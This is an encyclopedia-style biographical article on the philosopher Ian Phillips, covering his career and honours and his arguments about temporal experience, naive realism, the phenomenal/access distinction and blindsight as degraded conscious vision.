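# Ian Phillips: philosopher of perception and consciousness

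## Education, posts and honours

Ian Phillips is a British philosopher who works on perception, consciousness and the experience of time. Since 2019 he has held a joint professorship in philosophy and in psychological and brain sciences at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. In much of his work, he asks whether people experience things that they can respond to but deny perceiving. The best-known case is blindsight. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when they are made to guess about a light or a shape in that part, they are right more often than chance. Phillips thinks these patients may have weak conscious vision that they do not report, whereas most philosophers and scientists who write about blindsight treat it as perception without awareness.

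A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to smell coffee. It is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, guiding action and report. Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, introduced this distinction, and he and Phillips have argued for years over how far either kind of consciousness can occur without the other. Unconscious perception would be perceiving something without experiencing it, where one's performance shows that one perceived it.

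Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell signal from noise and how readily they say "yes". It assumes that every trial produces an inner response of some strength, even without a stimulus. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average responses to signal and to noise, in standard deviations. The response criterion is how strong an inner response must be before the person reports a stimulus, and a high criterion is called conservative.

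Two people can be equally sensitive to a stimulus but differ in how readily they report it. Suppose both have a d′ of 1, and their inner responses follow normal curves of equal spread. The first says "yes" whenever a response is more than half a standard deviation above the noise average, and so reports 69% of the stimuli but also says "yes" on 31% of the blank trials. The second says "yes" only above two standard deviations, and so reports just 16% of the stimuli but almost never raises a false alarm. Going by reports alone, the second person looks nearly blind. But in a forced choice, where they must say which of two intervals held the stimulus, both will be right about 76% of the time. So a "no" can come from caution, and a good forced-choice score alongside many denials does not by itself prove unconscious perception.

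### From physics to philosophy of mind

Phillips grew up in London. In Phi Beta Kappa's *2021 Lebowitz Award Winners on How We Perceive Our Selves*, a podcast interview from March 2022, he recalled struggling to choose a single subject for university, as British applicants usually must. He settled on Oxford's joint degree in physics and philosophy without really knowing what philosophy was. In his first year he was drawn to philosophy by logic and Descartes's *Meditations*. By his second he was reading Block's papers on consciousness, and he says he learned from them how a philosopher might engage with science.

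He studied for the degree at Magdalen College from 1999 to 2003 and graduated with first-class honours. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* of June 2026, he won the college's prize for its top science undergraduate in 2001 and the Gibbs Prize, for the philosophy papers in his final examinations, in 2003. He stayed at Magdalen for the BPhil, Oxford's two-year graduate degree in philosophy, and finished in 2005 with a distinction and the best performance of his year. His BPhil thesis, "Experience and Intentional Content", was already about perception.

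In 2005 Phillips began a doctorate at University College London (UCL), with the philosopher of perception M. G. F. Martin as his main supervisor. The same year he took up a Prize Fellowship, formally a Fellowship by Examination, at All Souls College, Oxford, which he held until 2012. All Souls, which has no undergraduates, elects a very few recent graduates each year through a written examination and supports them for several years while they do research or start another career. Phillips completed his doctorate and held his first teaching jobs during the fellowship.

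In his 2009 doctoral thesis, *Experience and Time*, he argued that the timing of experience must normally match the timing of what is experienced. On this view, if a person hears one word follow another, their experience of the first word also comes before their experience of the second. Three of the thesis's eight chapters share their titles with papers he published in 2010, 2011 and 2014.

In 2007–2008, while still a doctoral student, he worked part-time as a policy analyst and research fellow for the Russell Group, an association of research-intensive British universities. In 2009–2010 he lectured part-time at the University of Reading. He was a lecturer in philosophy at UCL from 2010 to 2013, and for the first two of those years he was also secretary to the governing body of All Souls.

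In 2013 he returned to Oxford as an associate professor, and later full professor, and as the Gabriele Taylor Fellow at St Anne's College. A Leverhulme Research Fellowship funded his project "Our Experience of Time" during his first year there. As a tutor, he also advised about fifteen students a year and ran admissions for five joint degrees.

The University of Birmingham appointed Phillips to its chair in philosophy of psychology in 2017. While holding that chair, he was also a visiting research scholar in Princeton's Program in Cognitive Science from 2017 to 2019. He lists an undergraduate course he taught at Princeton on the philosophy and science of consciousness in the autumns of 2017 and 2018. In spring 2018, he and Block taught a graduate seminar on the philosophy of perception at New York University.

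### A post in two departments

Phillips moved to Johns Hopkins in 2019 as a Bloomberg Distinguished Professor. These chairs began with a $350 million gift to the university in 2013 from Michael Bloomberg, a Johns Hopkins graduate and then mayor of New York. The university said in an early announcement, carried by Newswise, that it created them to foster collaboration across its divisions. Each holder therefore has appointments in at least two divisions or disciplines, which is why Phillips belongs to both the philosophy department and the department of psychological and brain sciences.

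Phillips's second affiliation involves working with psychologists. He has taught graduate modules with them on perception, neuropsychology and time perception, and he has served on the committees of doctoral students in psychology. In 2020 he and the Foundations of Mind Group, made up of Johns Hopkins researchers with theoretical interests in the mind, advertised a postdoctoral fellowship spanning philosophy, psychology and cognitive science.

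Before the move, Phillips wrote alone or with other philosophers, often about other people's experiments. The first experimental reports on his publication list are two conference abstracts from 2020. Six full experimental papers have followed since 2023, five of them with the Johns Hopkins psychologist Chaz Firestone.

He has kept his ties with Oxford, where he holds a visiting professorship in philosophy from 2026 to 2029.

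### Editing and books

Phillips edited *Mind & Language*, a journal that publishes philosophers, psychologists and linguists, from 2012 to 2017, and he has been a corresponding editor since. Since 2012 he has also been a consulting editor of *Timing & Time Perception*, a journal on how people and animals judge time. He chaired the programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology between 2014 and 2017.

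The only book on Phillips's list of publications is a collection he edited, *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Temporal Experience* (2017). It contains twenty-eight original papers, including his own long introduction. The early chapters are historical and start with Greek thought about time. Later chapters cover metaphysics and the psychology of timing, and the last part is on painting, cinema, dance and music.

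Phillips has not published a monograph. Around the time he moved to Johns Hopkins, he was planning one on perception and consciousness, focusing on subjects whose perception is hard to measure: infants, animals and people with brain damage. This is presumably *Detecting Consciousness*, which he listed as "in preparation" in his CV of March 2020. He left it out of the January and June 2026 versions but has not announced that he gave it up, so its status is unclear.

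Phillips writes on his home page that he is working on a biography of Gareth Evans, the Oxford philosopher of language and mind who died in 1980 at thirty-four. Evans's main work, *The Varieties of Reference*, came out two years later. Phillips gave a public lecture on Evans's life and work at Dulwich College, a school in London, in April 2024.

### Prizes

In 2011, two years after his doctorate, Phillips received his first major honour, the William James Prize of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. The association awards the prize each year to an early-career researcher for an outstanding published contribution to the study of consciousness. Under the current rules, candidates must be graduate students or within seven years of their doctorate. Phillips won for "Perception and iconic memory: what Sperling doesn't show", a paper on whether a classic experiment on iconic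 memory, the very brief store of visual information, shows that people experience more than they can access. He gave the prize lecture at the association's meeting in Kyoto. Most winners since then have been experimental scientists, but two other philosophers have won: Jennifer Windt in 2018, for a book on dreaming, and Jake Quilty-Dunn in 2020, for a paper that also dealt with iconic memory.

The editors of *The Philosopher's Annual* chose Phillips's "Afterimages and sensation" as one of the ten best philosophy articles of 2013. The article is about the coloured patches people see after looking at something bright, and what they reveal about the nature of visual experience.

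In 2014 the Centre for Philosophical Psychology at the University of Antwerp gave Phillips its annual essay prize, worth €2,000, for "Unconscious perception reconsidered", in which he questioned the evidence that people perceive things outside awareness. The journal *Analytic Philosophy* published the essay four years later. By then he had published several shorter pieces on the same theme, including a written debate with Block.

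Phillips received a Philip Leverhulme Prize in 2017. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, awards the prize for a body of research that has already won international recognition, to researchers whose future careers it considers exceptionally promising. Each winner gets £100,000 to spend on research over two or three years. The University of Birmingham (2017) reported that the trust gave thirty prizes that year, five of them in philosophy and theology, and that Birmingham staff won four of the thirty.

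In 2021 Phillips and Block shared the Lebowitz Prize, an award for philosophical achievement that the Phi Beta Kappa Society, an American honour society, gives together with the American Philosophical Association. Unusually, the prize goes to two philosophers who hold contrasting views on a topic of current interest and who must debate it at a public symposium. Each received $25,000, according to Phi Beta Kappa's *2021 Lebowitz Prize Awarded to Philosophers Ned Block and Ian Phillips* (2021). They debated "Perception, Consciousness and the Self" in Chicago in late February 2022. Block argues that perception can be unconscious and that people can experience more than they cognitively access, and Phillips rejects both claims. In the Phi Beta Kappa interview the following month, Phillips recalled that he had expected to be intimidated the first time he presented criticisms of so senior a philosopher's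 views, but said that Block's response was "great".

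## Philosophical arguments about time, perception and the study of consciousness

### The order of experience

Phillips's doctoral work was on time, and he still defends its central claim, that the experience of a sequence is itself a sequence in the same order. Suppose a pianist plays the notes C, E and G in quick succession. One listener hears all three notes, and another hears only the G. When the G sounds, both hear it, but the first listener also hears it as coming after the other notes. In *Perceiving Temporal Properties* (published online in 2008 and in print in 2010), Phillips asks what this difference consists in.

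William James and Edmund Husserl thought more was needed than the simple answer that one listener has just heard a C and an E and the other has just heard silence. If the pianist plays slowly, a listener can hear each note without hearing the notes as a series, so having experiences one after another does not guarantee an experience of succession. They concluded that anyone who experiences a succession must be aware of the whole of it at a single moment, which philosophers call the principle of simultaneous awareness.

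According to the specious present theory, which respects the principle, a momentary experience can represent a stretch of time. When the G sounds, the listener's experience at that instant represents C, then E, then G. According to the main competing theory, the listener perceives the G and has a very fresh memory of the other two notes. Phillips argues that neither theory can work unless its defenders give up the principle that motivated it.

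Phillips's case against the specious present theory rests on introspection. He says that when people try to attend to the timing of their own experience, they can only attend to the timing of what they hear and take the experience to match. So when they hear a chord, they will always judge that their experience of it was spread out in time. Phillips adds that experience cannot systematically differ from how it seems on rational reflection. If every experience of succession were instantaneous, people would always be wrong about how long those experiences last.

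The second premise is the doubtful one. Phillips needs only a weak form of it, that experience is at least sometimes as it seems, but an opponent can reply that people learn about the notes from introspection and nothing about the timing of the hearing. *Diachronic Unity and Temporal Transparency*, a paper largely about this argument, concludes that the argument fails and that the duration of an experience could coherently differ from the apparent duration of what is experienced.

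In *The Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014), Phillips replies to those who think people have no access to the timing of their experience. He gives the example of watching a traffic light change from amber to red. People can easily say which experience came first, but they reject the question of which experience was itself redder. This shifts the burden of proof to his opponents, who have to explain why people treat the two questions so differently. It does not rule out that people answer the first question by thinking about the lights rather than about their experience.

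In the 2014 chapter, Phillips also refines the claim to allow for cases where people misperceive the order of events. He says that experience matches the *apparent* order, which is the real one when perception is accurate. Experience may lag behind the world, and it need not copy details too fine for people to tell apart.

Daniel Dennett is the best-known opponent of this view. He argues that the brain can represent a flash as coming before a bang without representing the flash first, just as a novel can tell its story out of order. Phillips replies that novels, letters and pictures are poor comparisons because they do not unfold in time as experience does. Film does unfold in time, and within a scene it normally shows events in the order they happen.

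Dennett's main argument comes from experiments in which a later stimulus changes how people perceive an earlier one. In the "cutaneous rabbit" illusion, a device gives the arm fifteen very brief taps: five at the wrist, five 10 cm further up and five 20 cm up. People feel the taps as roughly evenly spaced, as if something were hopping along the arm. When they get only the first five, they feel all of them at the wrist. This raises the question of where a person feels the second tap just after it lands, before the later taps have arrived.

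One answer is that they feel the second tap at the wrist, then immediately forget this and remember it as further up. That would break the match between experience and its apparent objects. Another is that they become conscious of the second tap only after the later taps have influenced where it seems to be. Phillips's view allows for a delay, but some illusions of this kind would require more than 300 milliseconds, and Dennett thinks people respond consciously much faster than that.

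Phillips rejects the assumption behind the question. On his account, the basic units of experience are stretches of about half a second, and what a person experiences at an instant depends on the stretch around it. He compares this to a batsman watching a ball come down the pitch, who sees the ball's motion at any instant only because that instant belongs to a longer experience of it. Likewise, there is no fact about where the person feels the second tap that is independent of the taps that follow. With only five taps, the stretch is an experience of taps at the wrist, whereas with fifteen it is an experience of taps moving up the arm. The account therefore does not require the person to forget an earlier experience, or consciousness to be delayed until the later taps.

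This shows that the illusion is compatible with his view, but the experiment gives no separate reason to treat half-second stretches as basic, so it does not establish that the view is true. Phillips concedes that the explanation is "far from naïve". He also defers other objections, including reports that time slows down in moments of danger. He is still working on the problem, and his publication list for 2026 includes a commentary called "Postdiction and the speed of consciousness".

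### Naive realism and illusion

Experiences have duration but no colour or shape, so an experience of a red car cannot itself be red in the way that an experience of a series of notes can have the same order as the notes. Phillips nonetheless accepts naive realism, the view that perceiving is a direct relation to things in the world, which partly make up the experience. On this view, when someone sees a red car, the car and its redness are part of what makes the experience the one it is. According to representationalism, the main rival view, to have the experience is to represent the world as containing a red car, whether or not it does.

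Illusions are an obvious problem for naive realists. Under sodium streetlights, a red car can look orange. If the viewer's experience consists in a relation to the car and its redness, it is unclear where the orange comes from. In *Naïve realism and the science of (some) illusions* (2016), Phillips argued that a simple model of illusion drawn from vision science leaves room for a naive realist answer. In *Austerity and Illusion* (2020), Phillips and Craig French, a philosopher at the University of Nottingham, go further and argue that naive realists do not need a special theory of illusion.

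They first set out the argument against their own view. The car looks red in daylight and orange under the streetlights, so the two experiences differ in character. Experiences that differ in character must present different things to the viewer, so the car and its redness cannot be all that the viewer is presented with in both cases. Other naive realists have accepted this reasoning and looked for something extra in the scene. Mark Kalderon, for example, says that an orange look is one aspect of the car's red colour, and that the streetlights bring it out.

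French and Phillips reject what they call the Difference Principle, the assumption that experiences with different characters must present different things. They say philosophers have mostly taken it for granted. In their view, the viewer sees the same car and the same redness in both cases, but in different ways. The way someone perceives a thing depends on factors such as the light, their position and the make-up of their visual system. Ways of perceiving also play a part in accurate perception, so they are not introduced just to explain illusions.

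By a "way" of perceiving, they mean just perceiving under sodium streetlights, and a blue car seen in that way might look green. They do not mean that the viewer perceives "orangely", as if the orange came from the manner of perceiving and could occur without a car. The red car looks orange because, in that light, its red strikes the viewer as more like orange than like anything else. To explain this, they draw on the philosopher Bill Brewer's idea that the similarities that matter are similarities for the visual system.

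French and Phillips have written that to talk of "ways" of perceiving is simply to deny that what a person perceives fixes the character of their experience. Adam Pautz, a representationalist, objects in *A Look at French and Phillips' Naïve Realism* that "ways" then has no positive content. If "she sees the car in a different way" means only that her experience is different, it cannot explain why, which Pautz thinks is the main thing to explain.

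To fill the gap, Pautz suggests that the character of an experience might depend partly on how things strike the perceiver, or partly on the neural states by which they perceive those things. French and Phillips accept neither suggestion. They say that being struck by a similarity is a reaction to an experience and comes after it, and that neural factors are only some of the factors that produce different ways of perceiving. They call their account quietist and admit that it is "largely negative".

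Pautz also offers French and Phillips an argument he thinks is better than the one from illusion. He imagines twins whose eyes pick up exactly the same features of a tomato but whose brains process colour differently, so that it looks red to one and orange to the other. Since both perceive the same features, something else must account for the difference. French and Phillips agree that their view can handle this case. Pautz himself rejects the argument's starting point, that what people perceive partly makes up their experience.

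French and Phillips show that illusions refute naive realism only if one assumes the Difference Principle, which a naive realist can reject. But their reply to Pautz weakens their account of the streetlight case. If the viewer is struck by the likeness to orange after the experience, this may explain why the viewer calls the car orange, but not why the experience differed from the one in daylight.

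### The methodological puzzle

In 2012 Block bet that researchers would settle within a decade whether phenomenal consciousness requires access. Six years later they were no closer to agreement. In *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness* (2018), Phillips explains why he thinks the question is so hard.

A science of consciousness has to start from clear cases of conscious and unconscious states. Researchers identify these by what people say and deliberately do. But what people say and do is equally good evidence of access, since a person who reports a letter must have its identity available for report. So every clear case will involve both consciousness and access, or neither. It is therefore unclear how researchers could use these cases to show that consciousness sometimes occurs without access, or that it never does.

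Phillips takes the disputed claim to be that a state is conscious only if its content is *directly* available, without further processing, for a wide range of tasks such as reporting, reasoning and acting. He calls this the access hypothesis. Someone can reject it without believing in experiences that have no effects, because a conscious state might be available only indirectly, or might affect emotions instead of reasoning. Michael Cohen and Dennett had argued that consciousness without access is unscientific because nobody could test for it. Phillips says their argument works, at best, only against consciousness that has no function.

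He then goes through the experiments, including one in which Annelinde Vandenbroucke and colleagues showed people a display of rectangles for a quarter of a second. A second display followed, and people had to say whether a particular rectangle had changed orientation. If a cue pointed to that rectangle's place one second after the first display vanished, people did as well as if they had stored about ten rectangles. If the cue came only after the second display had appeared, the figure was just under six. The researchers concluded that people experience more than they hold in working memory.

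Phillips accepts that people stored the extra information but denies that this shows they experienced it. They might have stored the other rectangles unconsciously until the cue drew attention to one of them. Or the cued rectangle might never have become conscious, and only made the later one seem familiar or changed. The researchers also found that people's confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well in both conditions, and took this as a sign of consciousness. But they had asked about confidence only for rectangles the cue had already singled out.

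He treats evidence for the access hypothesis in the same way, even when it supports one of his own suggestions. He had proposed that a cue arriving after a display might affect what people experience of it. Claire Sergent and colleagues then found that cues up to 400 milliseconds after a stimulus made people less likely to say they had seen nothing, and concluded that a late cue can trigger conscious perception. Phillips replies that the cue may only have helped people retain something they had already experienced.

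Some researchers hope to avoid the puzzle by not asking for reports. Stefan Frässle and colleagues showed each eye a different image, which makes experience switch between the two, and tracked the switches through eye movements and pupil size. They compared these switches with a replay, in which the images on the screen really changed, and subtracted the brain activity common to both. Roughly speaking, activity in the frontal areas that many associate with access differed only when people also had to report the switches. Phillips says it does not follow that consciousness can do without those areas. The subtraction is a good way to find out what causes a switch, but people are conscious during the replay as well, so it could remove frontal activity that consciousness needs.

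In each case two accounts agree about what information the brain holds but disagree about which of it is conscious. Block thinks that, with enough evidence, one account will still explain it best. Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, proposes a way to investigate this by treating consciousness as a natural kind, like water. People first identified water by familiar liquid samples, and later learned enough about its nature to recognise samples that are not liquid. Similarly, researchers could collect states that are probably conscious, find the features that go with them and see whether these form one cluster or two. One cluster would support the access hypothesis, while two would suggest that consciousness and access are different.

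Phillips doubts that researchers could agree on the first step, since those who rely on what people say about their experience and those who rely on above-chance discrimination would collect different samples. He also thinks finding two clusters would not settle the matter. Block could say one was consciousness and the other access. But defenders of the access hypothesis already recognise "pre-conscious" information, which would become conscious if the person attended to it. They could say one cluster was pre-conscious processing and the other was consciousness and access together.

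Phillips concludes that, with present data and methods, "we do not know how to find out", though he does not say that the question is beyond science. He also concludes that both sides should be more humble.

### Two disputes in 2026

In late 2025, Mudrik, Faivre and two colleagues argued in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* that Block was wrong to treat phenomenal and access consciousness as two types of consciousness. They see them as two conditions that every conscious state must meet. The state's content must be potentially phenomenal, which means that the brain has organised it in a way that could give it a distinctive feel. Other systems in the brain must also have access to that content, so that it can make at least a minimal difference to thought or behaviour. If either condition is not met, the processing is unconscious.

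They hope this will reconcile two families of theories. According to sensory theories, the right processing in sensory areas is enough for consciousness, while according to cognitive theories, information must also reach other systems, for example through a brain-wide broadcast. If both conditions are necessary, each family may have explained half of the problem. They compare this to the case of two rival theories of colour vision that turned out to describe different stages of one process. They also distinguish access from report, so people could still experience more than they can say.

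Phillips replied to Mudrik and colleagues with *In defense of a distinction* (2026) in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, which had published their article. He first asks where Block's confusion is supposed to lie. He argues that Block can easily talk of conditions instead of types. One condition is that it be like something to be in a state, the other is that the state's content be available, and Block claims that a state could meet one without the other. Mudrik and colleagues themselves agree that the two concepts differ.

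He then makes two objections to the proposal. The first is that it applies Block's terms to a distinction philosophers already had. Uriah Kriegel had distinguished what makes an experience the particular experience it is from what makes it an experience at all, and Block had made a similar distinction between parts of the brain activity behind an experience. If "phenomenal" and "access" were used this way, Block's original distinction would remain, and people would still need words for it.

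Phillips's other objection is that the proposal is "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace". Block holds that a state can be phenomenally conscious without access. Mudrik and colleagues define consciousness in a way that rules this out, but a definition cannot show that Block is wrong.

The second objection is the stronger, but Mudrik and colleagues appeal to evidence as well as definition. They say that most experiments without reports still link parts of the prefrontal cortex to conscious vision, which counts against the idea that sensory areas are enough. But the same puzzle arises for this evidence. As Phillips pointed out in 2018, such activity might be a consequence of changes in experience, as when a person's attention shifts, rather than part of what makes the experience conscious.

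Phillips is defending Block's distinction as a concept here, arguing that researchers need it even to ask whether the two kinds of consciousness occur separately. He says that Block's claim that they do "may be empirically false", and he has spent years disputing Block's evidence for it.

In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science* (2026), Phillips responds to François Stockart and colleagues, who had recommended better ways to study unconscious processing in the hope of reducing disagreement. He welcomes most of their recommendations, then imagines that everyone has adopted them. In this scenario, researchers always measure both what people say they experienced and how well they perform. They use a graded scale of awareness and do not count "brief glimpse" as "unaware". They run enough trials to detect weak sensitivity, and include trials with no stimulus to separate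 sensitivity from a readiness to say "yes".

Even with better measurement, people would often perform above chance while reporting little or no awareness, as happens in blindsight and in healthy people when, for example, a second image quickly follows and masks the first. Researchers would still disagree about whether these people perceive unconsciously or have weak experiences that they do not report. The graded scale might settle some cases, but people would still have to decide how strong an experience must be before they call it a glimpse. Better measurement also would not show whether consciousness goes with sensitivity or with the response criterion. Phillips counts his own dispute over blindsight among those that better methods would not settle. The dispute between sensory and cognitive theories would also remain, because both can explain the same reports and performance.

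He concludes that the field should think harder about its foundations, by which he does not mean producing more theories. He thinks researchers should ask, for example, whether only reports about one's own experience can reveal it, or whether reports about the world and actions can also express a person's point of view. The commentary raises such questions without answering them. He makes a good case that better methods are not enough, but gives less reason to expect that work on foundations would bring agreement.

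### Machines

Mudrik and colleagues remark that an artificial intelligence system could have access to its own internal states without being conscious. Phillips does not address this in his reply, and his CV lists no paper on machine consciousness, though it does list three publications on related subjects. In 2025 he and many others, under the group name "IIT-Concerned", signed a letter in *Nature Neuroscience*, "What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?" The letter is about integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the integrated information that a system generates. In 2023 he and Firestone wrote a review for *Science* of George Musser's book on why physicists study consciousness and AI. The same year he co-authored a machine-learning paper on "prospective learning", or how to extrapolate to the future.

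## Reinterpreting the evidence for unconscious perception

Phillips's best-known arguments draw on experiments run by other researchers. He usually accepts the results but questions whether they support the claims about consciousness based on them.

### A cue that comes after the letters

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed grids of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all the letters but could name only about four. Sperling then tried playing a tone just after the grid vanished, with a pitch that indicated which row to report. People could name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they did not know the row in advance, they must still have held about nine of the twelve letters in some form when the tone sounded. Block and others conclude that people experience more letters in detail than they can report.

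In *Perception and Iconic Memory* (2011), Phillips accepts that people stored the letters but questions when they experienced them. The usual conclusion assumes the experience was complete before the tone, but the tone might work like the later taps in the cutaneous rabbit illusion. The brain could briefly hold information about every letter, and the tone could help determine which letters the person experiences distinctly. In that case, people need not have experienced more than they could report.

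This reply works only when the cue comes quickly, so Phillips needs a different reply for delays as long as those in Vandenbroucke's experiment. Even Sperling's results fit the usual account as well as they fit Phillips's.

### Blindsight as degraded conscious vision

The most studied blindsight patient, known as GY, lost almost all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere in a traffic accident when he was eight. The surviving part serves only the centre of his gaze. He says he has lost all vision to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. When Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright spot around his blind field and asked him to press a button when he saw something, he hardly ever pressed it except near the centre. Yet in some experiments he has identified the direction of a moving stimulus in that field almost perfectly.

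Lawrence Weiskrantz, who introduced the term "blindsight", concluded that good performance cannot show whether someone is aware of a stimulus. Building on this reading, some researchers infer that visual consciousness needs feedback to the primary visual cortex, and others infer that it needs higher processing in the prefrontal cortex.

In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), Phillips argues that blindsight patients like GY consciously see whatever they can discriminate. On his view, their vision in the blind field is very poor and differs in kind from normal vision, and they don't report it because their criterion for reporting that they see something is so conservative. The psychologists Campion, Latto and Smith made a similar suggestion in 1983, but most researchers think later evidence refuted it.

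A high criterion can hide much of a person's sensitivity to a stimulus. Suppose a person has a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of c = 2, where c is measured from the midpoint between the noise and signal averages. The signal average lies 0.75 above that midpoint, so the person says "yes" only when an inner response exceeds the signal average by 1.25 standard deviations. The person therefore says "yes" on about 11% of trials with a stimulus and 0.3% of trials without one. If half the trials are blank, the person answers correctly 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

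Now suppose the stimulus appears in one of two intervals and the person must say which. They can pick the interval that produced the stronger response, however weak both were. The difference between the two responses averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of √2, so they choose correctly about 86% of the time.

The criterion in the illustration is close to GY's, which Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured at 1.867 in yes-or-no trials and about zero in forced choice. Phillips points out that healthy people also tend to be more conservative the less sensitive they are, and he considers GY's value extreme but not exceptional. The arithmetic shows that GY could answer no to most stimuli and still guess well in forced choice, but it leaves open whether he experiences the signals that fall below his criterion.

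### Objections from performance

Researchers can get GY to perform equally well in both fields by weakening the stimuli in his good field. In one such experiment, he reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind field. The philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau emphasize this result in their reply to Phillips, *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*. They ask why GY would apply such different criteria if he does equally well in both fields.

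Phillips answers that people can perform equally well using different experiences. One driver might tell that a traffic light means stop by its colour, and a colour-blind driver by its position. GY may likewise be reluctant to describe the strange impressions in his blind field as seeing, even when they are as useful for the task as ordinary vision. Phillips finds something similar in an experiment on healthy people by Lau and Richard Passingham. They showed people a shape followed by a mask, at two delays that made the shape equally easy to identify. People reported seeing the shape less often at the shorter delay. But at that delay the shape and the mask fuse into a single object, so people may identify the shape without having a separate shape to report.

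Azzopardi and Cowey raised a more technical difficulty. According to the standard theory, d′ in a two-interval task should be √2 times d′ in a yes/no task. GY's results fitted this rule for moving stimuli, but for static ones he did better in forced choice than his yes/no answers predicted, as if he could use a signal in forced choice that he could not use to say "yes".

Phillips adopts an explanation that Azzopardi and Cowey themselves suggested. The calculation assumes that the criterion stays fixed. If it moves from trial to trial, yes/no answers become noisier and sensitivity looks lower than it is. For example, a criterion that varied with a standard deviation of 1 would make a true d′ of 1.5 look like 1.06. Forced choice does not have this problem because it needs no such criterion.

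To explain why GY's criterion would be unstable only for static stimuli, Phillips suggests that people steady their criteria by drawing on past experience of similar stimuli. GY relies on his good field in daily life, so he has little such experience in his blind field, except perhaps of movement. Michel and Lau reply that there is no evidence that he uses movement in his blind field either. They propose that GY does not experience the static stimuli, and so has nothing to anchor his answers to. Phillips calls his account speculative, and the data do not show which account is correct.

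In a different test, Navindra Persaud and Cowey showed GY a grating in one of two quadrants and asked him to name the quadrant where it had *not* appeared. As the contrast increased, he did better in his good field but made more errors in his blind field. At high contrast in the blind field, he chose the grating's actual location 62% of the time, against 64% when he was told to choose it. Persaud and Cowey concluded that he could not have perceived the grating consciously, or he would have used the information to avoid choosing its location.

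Phillips replies that GY may have chosen the quadrant with the stronger signal unless he thought he had seen the grating, in which case he chose the other one. If he needed very strong evidence to think he had seen it, he would rarely switch, so the two instructions would give almost the same result. This explanation fits the data, though nobody has shown that GY followed such a rule. Phillips also asks why unconscious information should be available for a slow, deliberate choice but not for choosing the opposite quadrant, and the standard reading doesn't obviously explain this.

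Other critics point out that patients rarely act on stimuli in the blind field without prompting. In a much-repeated example, a thirsty patient does not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. Phillips answers that people reach only for what they think is there, so a conservative criterion would suppress actions as well as reports. He adds that no blindsight patient would recognise a glass. Weiskrantz's first patient, DB, for example, could tell an X from an O but not a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides.

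The last objection comes from a betting study in which GY detected 70% of stimuli correctly but placed the best bet on his answers only 48% of the time, which suggested that he did not know when he was right. Phillips replies that GY may just have disliked the risk of losing. He also notes that the best strategy was to bet high every time, which requires no awareness. Michel and Lau point to a later experiment in which GY bet high as often in the blind field as in the good one, although his bets followed his accuracy less closely. This makes caution an unlikely explanation. GY may still have experienced something, because people can misjudge their own accuracy about things they consciously see.

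### What patients report

If GY's vision is conscious but under-reported, changing the question should produce more reports. When Stoerig and Barth asked GY to press the button when he was "aware" of something, rather than when he "saw" it, he responded across large parts of his blind field. In another experiment, researchers told him where a flashing black disc would appear. At two locations he was right on 98% and 97% of trials, reported awareness on 65% and 62%, and said he was "seeing a lot".

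The response options can also affect what patients report. A patient called SL, given only the options "seen" and "guessed", counted weak experiences as guesses. On a four-point scale, she performed at chance when she chose "no experience". Phillips takes this as strong support for his view, but Michel and Lau note that SL was at chance in four of the five tasks and still reported awareness on more than half the trials. Her awareness therefore often gave her no information about the feature she had to judge.

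Phillips also tries to work out what blindsight is like. GY could tell red from blue 92% of the time, but only 48% if he opened his eyes after the colour had appeared. He seems to have been detecting a change rather than a colour. Phillips suggests that parts of the blind field stand out from their surroundings without appearing to have a colour or shape. Another patient, EY, said of a light he could reach for, "It looks like nothing at all." GY has compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background", and healthy people describe some kinds of apparent motion in much the same way.

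Michel and Lau accept that patients have some experience of some stimuli. They object that an experience of something merely standing out cannot explain how patients tell one feature from another. The reports contain a partial answer. GY said that red gave him a stronger feeling than green, so he could have told them apart by strength alone. Stoerig and Barth suggest that sensing where a moving object appears and disappears might be enough to tell its direction. But Phillips claims that experience underlies *every* successful discrimination, and the reports are not enough to establish that.

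GY may also be unusual. Phillips cites two patients with similar damage who nearly always reported seeing and whose criteria were only about 0.3 and 0.4. Michel and Lau think the exceptional patients are the ones that matter, since a single clear case of performance without awareness would be enough to show that unconscious perception exists.

Phillips has used the same approach on newer data. Clémentine Garric and colleagues tested eight stroke patients with forced-choice tasks and a new awareness scale. Phillips (2019) examined the raw data and argued that a puzzling pattern in two patients was probably due to very conservative criteria, which make sensitivity hard to estimate. Garric's team answered him in *Making sense of blindsense* (2020).

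### Where the criterion lies

Michel and Lau's main objection is that a conservative criterion may be perceptual. They distinguish the response criterion, which governs when a person says "yes", from a perceptual criterion, the amount of sensory activity needed for any experience. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, yet people do not constantly have faint experiences of elephants. Damage to the visual cortex might weaken the signals without changing the perceptual criterion. A patient's signals could then be good enough for forced choice but too weak for experience, and the patient would say "no" because they saw nothing.

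The answers alone cannot distinguish this patient from one who sees faintly and is reluctant to say so. Michel and Lau therefore look for other evidence of perceptual criteria. In some illusions, a sound changes what people see, which appears in the analysis as a shift in criterion. In mice, researchers shifted the criterion by altering activity in the primary visual cortex, with little effect on sensitivity. They varied the activity unpredictably from one presentation to the next, too fast for the mice to have changed their strategy.

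Phillips considered perceptual criteria in his original article. He doubts that they exist, partly because they resemble the fixed thresholds that signal detection theory replaced. His main reply is that response criteria already explain the data, so a second kind of criterion is unnecessary. He adds that GY's reports change with the instructions and the response options, which are more likely to affect what a person says than what they see. GY also has motives to deny seeing. He has taken part in studies since early adulthood, reads the literature about himself and appears in documentaries, and his scientific importance depends on his performing without awareness.

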